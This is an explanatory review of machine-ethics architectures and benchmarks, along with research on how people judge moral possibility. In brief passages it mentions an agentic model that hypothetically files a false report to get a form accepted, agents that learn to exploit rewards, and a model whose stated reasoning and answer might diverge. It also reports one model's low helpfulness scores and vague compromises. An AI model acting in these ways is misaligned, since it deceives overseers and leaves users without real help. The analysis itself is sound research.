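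If the person on the bridge would move on after one step, waiting would reduce rescues roughly in proportion to the chance of drowning in that step. At a chance of 0.10, rescues would fall by 76, from 761 to about 685, while the number of people knocked into dangerous water would fall from 456 to zero. Dargasz did not test a robot that waits, so the actual figures could differ, but the ranking is hard to defend once the judge has seen numbers like these.

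### When the surroundings change

The robot's rules are explicit, but it learns how to follow them, and what it has learned can stop working when the environment changes. In another test, a person who never moves blocks one of two bridges. Dargasz trained both agents with the left bridge blocked, then moved the person to the right bridge.

| Agent | Deliveries in 1,000 runs | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
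| Reason-based, no retraining | 1,000 | 438 |
| Reason-based, new push predictor | 586 | 0 |
| Reason-based, new push predictor and delivery network | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reward-trained, no retraining | 477 | 195 |
| Reward-trained, trained again from the start | 1,000 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot pushed 438 people because its predictor did not detect the danger. It had the right rule and no conflicting duty, so checking its moral rules would not have revealed the problem.

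The second row shows that an agent can fail at its task when a shield blocks the only route it has learned. The predictor now kept the robot off the right bridge, but the delivery network still steered it there, and the robot often wandered into the water. A robot that had learned its route without a shield did even worse. It made no deliveries in 1,000 runs once Dargasz switched the shield on, because it kept trying to enter the blocked bridge. When she trained it with the shield on from the beginning, it took the other bridge and delivered every time. A designer therefore cannot rely on a finished agent to do its job after adding a moral filter.

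Separate networks make some repairs easier. When Dargasz moved the place where people fall in, rescues dropped to 99 in 1,000 runs, and replacing the rescue network raised them to 417. The reward-trained agent's rescues dropped to 61 and recovered to 817, but only after she recalculated the weight of the moral rewards and retrained the whole agent. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, that calculation exceeded its two-hour limit. The reason-based robot still delivered every parcel there, and it pushed 40 people in 40 conflicts. The timeout counts against one method of setting rewards, and other methods may scale better.

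Both agents can also be too strict. In one test the person in the water could not get out alone but was in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route would have let the agent deliver its parcel on the way. Both agents still took the shortest path to the person.

The experiments show that a robot can learn a simple set of rules from a programmed judge and act on them, but not that people would give consistent corrections. Baum and colleagues do expect people to find this kind of criticism natural. Dargasz argues on philosophical grounds that the robot is trustworthy and its actions morally justifiable, assuming that its rules are sound.

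### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the design to almost any kind of agent, including those based on language models. They object to agents in which a single learned policy handles both the task and the moral constraints, because nobody can then see why the agent chose an action or dispute one of its norms separately. GRACE, the Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, divides each decision into three steps:

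- permitted types = moral module (observation)
- proposed action = decision module (permitted types, observation)
- action = guard (proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The moral module uses default rules to decide which types of action, such as protecting private data or reporting a risk of harm, are permissible. The decision module contains the original agent and looks within those types for the concrete step that best serves the agent's goal. The guard blocks the step if it is not of a permitted type. A moral adviser, either a person or a committee, corrects mistakes in the same way as the judge at the bridge.

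One example is an imaginary AI therapist with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule has priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the only permitted type of action is to protect it. The therapist cannot alert anybody and does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that applied in this case.

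The patient then writes again, asking the therapist not to intervene. The new rule takes priority over privacy, but it is not ranked against the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits both reporting the risk and respecting his wish, and leaves the choice to the decision module. If that module proposes a phone call, the guard checks, for example, whether the number belongs to an emergency service.

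The earlier design would have chosen between the two duties at random. Jahn and colleagues improve on this by letting the decision module take into account how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether help would arrive in time. But the module may also take into account the therapist's own goal, so the hardest moral question in the example goes to the part of the system that pursues that goal. A cautious designer could send such unresolved conflicts to a person.

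The guard's check is also harder here than on a grid, because deciding whether a paragraph of advice respects a patient's wishes takes judgment, unlike comparing a phone number with a list. Jahn and colleagues accept that for some agents this check will be probabilistic at best.

The researchers work through the therapy case on paper. They cite two prototypes, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. They plan to measure how much performance an agent loses, how reliably it follows the norms, and whether it can take advice from real human overseers.

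### Judges that supply rewards

Chaput combines moral rules and learning in the opposite way. In his thesis, summed up in the chapter *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, symbolic judges evaluate learning agents' actions and turn the verdicts into rewards. The agents represent people who share energy in a simulated smart grid, and each decides how much to use or pass on. One set of judges is a simplified version of Cointe and colleagues' agents, with a separate judge for each moral value. The other uses graphs of arguments for and against an action.

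No action is forbidden, so an agent can accept a poor verdict now to get better ones later. The judges only need to assess the current step, because the agents learn to take the future into account. People can also read the judges' rules, which makes it easier to notice and fix a reward that agents have learned to exploit.

Chaput found that agents can learn from such judges, but the results were weaker than he had hoped, especially with the judges based on Cointe and colleagues' model. He suspects that his rules were too simple. These judges also produced a fixed number of verdicts for each action, while the argument graphs could produce any number, which made the reward more finely graded.

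His treatment of dilemmas adds something the other designs lack. For each moral value, an agent compares the reward it expects from an action with what the action would earn if it always received the highest reward. This gives a score between 0 and 1, and each user sets a minimum score for each moral value. Suppose one action scores 0.9 on comfort and 0.5 on fairness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. A user who requires 0.7 on both faces a dilemma because neither action meets both minimums. A user who requires 0.5 on both does not, since both actions qualify. In a dilemma, the agent asks the user to choose an action and to specify the range of similar situations in which it should repeat that choice.

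Users can therefore give different answers in different situations without weighting their values. But the thresholds are soft limits, and an agent can still learn to do something every user would forbid if the judges' rewards fail to discourage it. Chaput calls the work a proof of concept and says it would need field tests with people.

### What the moral constraint costs

A designer may want to know how much of the task an agent gives up to act morally. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the task and the ethics separate in a way that allows this to be measured. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, state the problem as

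- maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

Here V^π is the value of policy π for the task, and ρ is a moral principle that accepts or rejects the whole policy. A shield tests one step at a time, but ρ can take later steps into account, so it could accept a surgeon's cut provided she then stitches the wound.

Let π* be the best policy without the principle and π*ρ the best policy that satisfies it. The price of morality is

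- ψ = ‖V^π*ρ − V^π*‖∞

which is the largest loss of task value from any state. If each step costs the bridge robot 1, and the principle costs it one step of waiting from one starting square and eight steps of rescuing from another, the price is 8. This figure does not show how often the loss occurs or what anybody gains by it, and a rescue that costs eight steps is obviously worth it. A high price tells designers to look again at the principle or the task. The principle may even prevent the agent from completing the task at all.

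Svegliato and colleagues applied the approach to divine command theory, prima facie duties (duties that can give way to stronger ones) and virtue ethics. They tested it in driving simulations and in a user study with experts in planning and robotics.

Dargasz counted deliveries, and in the main test both agents completed all of them. This count does not show how much the moral rules delay her robot, which arrives later when it stops to rescue somebody. Measuring that delay would require the delivery times of a robot with no moral rules.

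### How learning agents score on moral dilemmas

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a common test for learning agents. It has 98 scenarios based on the trolley problem, in which an agent must reach a goal on a grid while trolleys threaten people, animals or robots. Designers rank the moral norms, and the agent receives a score between 0 and 1 for each. The overall score is a weighted average in which a higher norm counts for far more than all the lower ones together. With two norms and the paper's example settings, the weights are 200 and 1.

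In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing. It can divert the trolley towards three people, or push one person onto the track to save the five. Dividing the deaths by five, as Rosen and colleagues do, gives these scores:

| Action | Avoiding personal harm ranked first | Minimising deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (five die) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley (three die) | 0.997 | 0.403 |
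| Push one person (one dies) | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The weights enforce the ranking, but they make the score hard to interpret. Under the first ranking, letting two more people die lowers an agent's score by only 0.002.

Rosen and colleagues trained agents in several ways. One learned only from the task reward, and another also lost reward for breaking norms. Two used safe reinforcement learning methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which are designed to maximise task reward while keeping moral costs below a limit. The table shows four of their 14 results, along with the result for an agent that acts at random.

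| Scenario | Task reward only | Moral penalty in the reward | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch, avoiding personal harm ranked first | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.467 |
| The same with self-sacrifice as an option | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.955 |
| Standard switch, fewest harmed | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.297 |
| Switch7, a complex switch case, fewest harmed | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.051 |

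The agent with moral penalties did best in all 14. The agent that learned only the task did worse than random in 12, and PPO-Lagrangian, which limits moral cost as a constraint, did worse than random in 13. Such a limit evidently does not guarantee good conduct.

None of these agents had a shield, so the results do not show how a reason-based robot would perform. But they weaken the case against moral rewards, as does the reward-trained agent that pushed nobody off the bridge. If designers know the environment and can calculate suitable penalties, an agent can learn to respect a strict ranking. However, the penalties in MoralityGym use the same weights as the score, so the winning agent trained on almost exactly what the test measures. The remaining arguments for a shield are that designers may set the penalties badly and that somebody may want to know why the agent acted as it did.

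### Whether the agent represents what is right

A theory of the good rates actions, while a theory of the right determines which one to do. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) look for both in a reinforcement learning agent. Goodness comes in degrees and allows for neutral cases, but an action is either right or wrong. A reward also comes in degrees, so it can represent how good something is or a reason in its favour, but not its being right. Rightness can be defined only through the policy, with an action being morally right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward.

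This requires a reward that represents only morality, which some agents lack. In one project, researchers taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent switched between a policy for winning points and one learned from demonstrations of good behaviour, but the rewards behind the second policy mixed game points with moral penalties. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the system gives no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral.

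Even a purely moral reward, if it is a single number, suggests that an action can be good in only one way. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore prefer agents with several moral rewards, such as those of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, but object that these agents rank their values in the same order in every situation. Keeping a promise matters less than saving a drowning child, for example, but might matter more than a child's welfare in another situation.

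The three projects Knoks and Slavkovik examine all rely on rewards, but their criteria also apply to the reason-based robot. The robot represents reasons as default rules and derives what it ought to do from them before it consults any learned value. It can therefore explain an overall verdict by the reasons behind it, as they ask. Their objection to fixed rankings still applies, since the robot puts rescue above not pushing whatever the odds. GRACE could relax this ranking because its rules can combine premises, such as that somebody is drowning and that the bridge will be clear in a moment.

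The promise example also shows why a defeated reason still matters. Someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a child acts rightly but may still owe the friend an apology. A reward-trained agent that combines everything into one total keeps no record of the promise. When the reason-based robot pushes one person off the bridge to save another, its record still includes the rule it overrode, so it could report that it had a reason not to push.

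## How people and language models deliberate about moral choices

The reason-based robot can report a rule it overrode because its designers made it derive each decision from explicit rules. People were not designed to decide this way, and psychologists have evidence that people in a hurry do not separate what is possible from what is morally permissible. Testing the two separately could still be a good design for a robot, even if no person reasons that way, because a common human way of thinking can be a poor guide for a robot.

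### Immoral acts that seem impossible

In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) gave people stories and asked which actions were possible. In one such story, a man's car breaks down on the way to the airport, and he could take a taxi, sell the car in exchange for a lift, hijack the next car that passes, or try to levitate. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer and half had as long as they liked (Phillips, 2017, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*). Both groups judged the same 144 possibilities.

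People answering under a time limit called immoral or irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while people with time to reflect rarely did. The time limit made no real difference for ordinary actions, such as taking a taxi.

Phillips and Cushman conclude that adults have a default sense of what is possible, which they use before reflecting and which excludes much of what is immoral or irrational. They also found that this default sense, more than what people consider possible after reflecting, explains other judgments, such as whether somebody was forced to act. For example, a cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint could in principle fight the robber, but most people would say she had no choice.

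In the ethical judgment process, the function that finds feasible actions takes beliefs as input but no moral rules. Hijacking a car is therefore feasible if there is a car and the agent is strong enough to take it. People who reflect give answers close to the model's, while people in a hurry seem to apply moral standards when judging feasibility.

A less interesting explanation is that people with a second and a half to respond may answer an easier question, such as whether hijacking a car is sensible, and press "impossible" because the answer is no. The result about force does not rule out this explanation, since a general sense of what is sensible could affect those judgments too.

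Cushman told the *Harvard Gazette* (2017) that ignoring immoral options is practical because it leaves people with the options worth their time. But a person who could never imagine wrongdoing would struggle to guard against robbery. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips suggests that people have a second system, unconstrained by morality, for foreseeing what others might do to them. An artificial agent needs the same ability if it has to predict or judge the conduct of others. A robot guarding a warehouse, for example, has to know that a burglar can climb through the skylight, even if the robot's own rules forbid burglary.

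### Replications, and the effect in reverse

Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the timed test in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. They found the effect again, and its strength varied with how immoral the act was. They had also expected a wartime setting to change the pattern, because soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians. They report that the setting did not change it in the way they predicted. A programmer can write an exception for combat into an agent's moral rules, but quick human judgments may respond less to such exceptions, though one failed prediction is weak evidence for that.

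In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno, Mischel and Phillips looked for the reverse effect, of possibility on moral judgments. They wrote 12 stories with 20 actions each. In one story, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. Her 20 actions include serving ice cream, lying that the cake is nut-free, postponing the party for a month, discovering a nut-free cake in the house and zapping the nuts out of the cake.

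The researchers recruited 584 people to judge the morality of these 240 actions. Each participant answered one of five questions, such as whether the action was morally acceptable or whether the person should do it. Another 192 people judged whether the actions were possible. Fast answers took less than 1.55 seconds.

The possibility judgments repeated the 2017 finding, because people who answered fast were again more likely to say that immoral and irrational actions were impossible. For the moral judgments, speed made people more likely to reject improbable, irrational and physically impossible actions, but had no significant effect on immoral ones. The researchers then measured how closely the different judgments agreed across actions:

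| Measure | Fast moral judgments | Slow moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation among the five moral questions, all actions | 0.970 | 0.885 |
| The same, immoral actions only | 0.829 | 0.226 |
| Correlation with fast judgments of possibility | 0.676 to 0.797 | 0.528 to 0.708 |
| Significant correlations with fast possibility within one kind of action | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

The second row is relevant to designers who borrow moral vocabulary from deontic logic, which distinguishes permission from obligation. "Acceptable" is close to permission, and "should" is closer to obligation. People also distinguish the two when they reflect on an immoral act, but under time pressure their answers to the "acceptable" and "should" questions become much more alike.

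In Acierno and colleagues' study, haste does not seem to have simply made people answer at random or say "no" more often. The correlations rose, whereas random answers would have lowered them. People in a hurry were also more likely to call physically impossible events possible, which a general tendency to say "no" would have made less likely.

The effect sizes for the first two rows are very large (3.37 and 3.08 standard deviations), but they overstate the evidence because the ten pairs of questions behind them were made from only five questions and so are not independent. The slow averages also come from fewer people, about 211 after exclusions compared with 302, which makes them noisier and lowers their correlations. This could explain part of the gap, but not why reflection separated the questions most where their meanings differ most.

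Another problem is that some of the improbable "actions", such as discovering a nut-free cake, are matters of luck. It is odd to ask whether luck is morally acceptable, so people who said "no" may have been reacting to the oddness of the question.

If the findings hold, a quick feasibility test can keep someone from considering a moral question. Suppose a man collapses in the street and the nearest defibrillator is behind the glass door of a closed shop. A passer-by who treats smashing the door as impossible never asks whether it would be right this time. An agent that tests feasibility and moral permissibility separately counts smashing the door as feasible, so it has to consider whether it is right.

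### Which options come to mind

A screening model only tests candidate actions that somebody has already supplied. Phillips argues that people start with a small set of options, rather than starting with everything that is technically possible and ruling options out until a few good ones remain.

In *How we know what not to think* (2019), Phillips, Morris and Cushman review research from across the cognitive sciences and find that people by default consider actions that are likely to occur and generally valuable. Their earlier paper, *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (2016), describes a mechanism in which habit brings to mind a few actions that have usually turned out well, regardless of the present circumstances. The person then plans by working out what each action would lead to now. Their simulations show that this mechanism balances the effort of planning well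 against the quality of the choice, and they report eight experiments that support it.

In *Generating options and choosing between them*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues report nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. They found that people rely on cached values to bring options to mind. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an option generally is, and looking one up takes much less effort than predicting an outcome. Someone choosing a restaurant for a guest with a nut allergy might first think of three places she likes, then ask which of them can cook without nuts.

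This is closer to an ordinary BDI agent, which generates a few options and then filters them, than to a program that rates every candidate on every test. A short list also gives a faulty moral test fewer chances to let a bad action through. If the test has an independent 1% chance of passing each bad candidate, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39% with 50 bad candidates and about 5% with five.

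But an action's cached value can differ from its moral value. If cheating has usually worked for someone, it may be among the first things he thinks of. The method is also likely to miss good actions that are unusual. A woman who has never offered a stranger a bed for the night may not think of it when a snowstorm closes the station, and then she can't choose it, whatever moral test she applies to the options she does think of.

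### Moral considerations that compete for attention

Stan Franklin's group developed the LIDA model as a general account of human cognition. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, by Wallach, Franklin and Allen, describes how LIDA could make moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for all other decisions. The model allows for cases in which a person has stored a moral rule but does not think of it in time for it to affect the decision.

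LIDA is a computer version of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes running at the same time. Groups of them, called coalitions, compete for attention. The winning coalition's content is broadcast to all the other processes, and this brings in the processes that select an action. LIDA repeats this cycle five to ten times a second. Quick moral reactions can take a single cycle, while deliberation takes many.

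Suppose a woman running for a train passes a stranger struggling with a pram. One coalition contains the departure board and her fear of being late, and another contains the stranger and a rule about helping people. If the first coalition wins every cycle until she is on the train, the rule has no effect, even though she would endorse it if asked. This cannot happen in the ethical judgment process, because the moral evaluation checks every candidate action against all the stored rules.

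Wallach and colleagues want a hybrid system that proposes responses based on feelings and learned tendencies and evaluates them against explicit principles. Its stated purpose is to consider as much morally relevant information as possible in the time available. That is realistic for an agent that has to act within seconds, and most other screening models don't account for time limits. But rules in their LIDA architecture must compete for attention and may not receive it, so the architecture alone cannot provide a hard filter. A designer who wanted one would have to add a check after LIDA selects an action.

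The evidence for LIDA as an account of moral thought is indirect. Wallach and colleagues cite studies that favour global workspace theory, and they present their account of moral decisions as a proposal. They accept that some moral decisions may need further mechanisms, which they do not describe.

### Anticipated pride and shame

In *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (2013), Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo add emotions to a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. They are designing virtual characters, such as companions and counsellors, that have to behave believably and show empathy.

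Each of the agent's values has an importance and a list of conditions that violate it. When the agent believes that one of these conditions holds, the value is "at stake" and the agent adopts the goal of restoring it. It then forms plans for its moral and personal goals, and predicts how each plan would make it feel. Satisfying a personal goal would bring joy, acting on a value pride, and violating a value shame. The agent prefers the plan with the best emotional reward.

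In their example, Max wants a chocolate and can get one only by stealing Mary's. The strength of a feeling about a goal depends on the goal's importance multiplied by the plan's chance of success, less something for effort. Suppose the chocolate has an importance of 0.9, honesty has an importance of 0.7, the theft takes no effort, and the agent simply subtracts shame from joy:

- Mary is looking away, and the chance of success is 0.9: 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.11, so Max steals.
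- Mary is watching, and the chance of success is 0.6: 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.16, so Max does not steal.

Max values honesty equally in both cases, but he is honest only when theft is difficult. People plausibly behave this way, and Battaglino and colleagues say they want to simulate practical reasoning about values, not idealise it. But valuing honesty this way is as weak a safeguard as any other finite penalty, whereas a hard filter would stop the theft in both cases.

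In the model, an action deserves praise only if the agent did it for the sake of a value, but it deserves blame if its effects put a value at stake, whatever the motive. If Max returns a lost chocolate to impress somebody, he earns no praise for honesty. Cointe and colleagues' trust score would count the return in his favour because it doesn't depend on motives.

### Whether explicit rules justify a decision better

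In response to models like this, Cointe and colleagues argue that an observer should be able to follow the reasoning behind a decision, and that an agent should be able to distinguish its moral motives from its other motives.

"I would have felt ashamed" explains why Max left the chocolate, but it does not show that taking it would have been wrong. A man brought up to be ashamed of accepting help could give the same reason for refusing it. If a program adds shame and joy into a single total, the total also doesn't show whether a moral reason or an ordinary one decided the matter.

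The first point is weaker against this rival because Battaglino and colleagues also argue for stating values explicitly, so that the agent can reason about them. An observer could look up which value was at stake, how important it was and how much joy outweighed it. The record might even reveal more than a list of principles, since it would show that Max knew the theft was dishonest and did it because he badly wanted the chocolate.

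Explicit rules also justify only the part of the decision they cover. A record of the agent's ethical judgments shows why it chose one option over another, but not why it considered those options. If a program generated its options from habit, as people seem to, its moral faults could lie in the options it never considered. To justify the whole decision, the designer would also need to record how the program generated its options.

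Battaglino and colleagues quote the philosopher Susan Stark, who reports an argument that agents cannot fully perceive moral situations without emotional engagement. For example, sympathy may make a person notice that a stranger needs help. If so, an agent would have a reason to use something like emotion when forming beliefs about a situation, and it could still judge its options by rules afterwards.

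### Scoring a language model's moral reasoning

Large language models can write out moral reasoning at length without any explicit store of beliefs, desires or rules. Like other agents with learned policies, they have no list of principles for a designer to inspect, so researchers evaluate the reasoning they write. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a test that scores both the reasoning and the verdict.

The test has 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. In others, the model decides as an autonomous agent, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, with weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model then checked which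 criteria each answer met.

The experts sorted the criteria into five kinds. The table gives the percentage of criteria that the written thinking of 14 models satisfied. A model satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what the criterion describes.

| Kind of criterion | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasons clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
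| Weighs considerations against each other logically | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helps to resolve the dilemma | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoids harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The text of *MOREBENCH* gives lower averages for logic (41.5%) and harmlessness (77.5%) than its table does, but the individual models' scores average to the table's figures. Either way, the models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations. Part of the difference may be that it is easier to score well on avoiding harm, because an answer that recommends nothing cannot recommend anything harmful. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 82.5% of the criteria on harm and 32.3% of those on helpfulness. *MOREBENCH* reports that the model often analysed dilemmas in a detached way and proposed compromises without concrete steps.

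Results on tests of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and user preference did not predict the scores, with correlations between −0.245 and 0.216. The largest model in a family never had the best main score, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps and so meet more criteria. The models tested were from 2025, and later ones may do better.

In a separate set of 150 cases, the researchers told the models which moral theory to use. The models averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on act utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics. A designer who tells a model which moral theory to follow should therefore expect some theories to work better than others.

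To check that the criteria did not favour one verdict, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which is not a significant difference. The scores therefore measure how well a model reasoned about a dilemma, not whether it reached the right answer. They also don't show whether a model deliberates in stages, because a model earns points for mentioning and weighing the relevant points, which it can do in any order or after it has settled on a verdict.

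### From a stated reason to an action

The important question about a language model that acts is whether its reasoning determines what it does. *MOREBENCH* partially tests this by comparing each model's score for its thinking with the score for its final answer. The correlation across models was 0.209 before correcting for length and 0.472 after, and the corrected figure could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Even a perfect correlation would show only that models that think well also answer well. A model could score highly on both by arguing skilfully for one option in its thinking and for a different one in its answer. For the commercial models, the researchers also mostly had only summaries of the thinking.

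The final answers are also only text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the step from moral judgment to moral behaviour as a separate topic. It defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the program that writes the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model. Such an agent's behaviour therefore depends on the harness and the tools as well as on the model. A model's answer might be that it would never bend a reporting rule, yet the same model might submit a false report when a form rejects the true figure and the task is to get the form accepted.

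A direct test would give an agent the same dilemma twice, once as a question and once as a task with working tools, and compare its verdict with its action. The researcher would then change one morally relevant fact, such as whether a patient had consented. If the agent's stated reason guides its choice, changing the fact it cites should change its action, not just its explanation.

A designer can limit what such an agent does without waiting for the results. The guard in GRACE, for example, checks the action itself, so it can stop a false report whether the agent's moral reasoning was sincere, confused or absent, as long as it can detect that the report is false.
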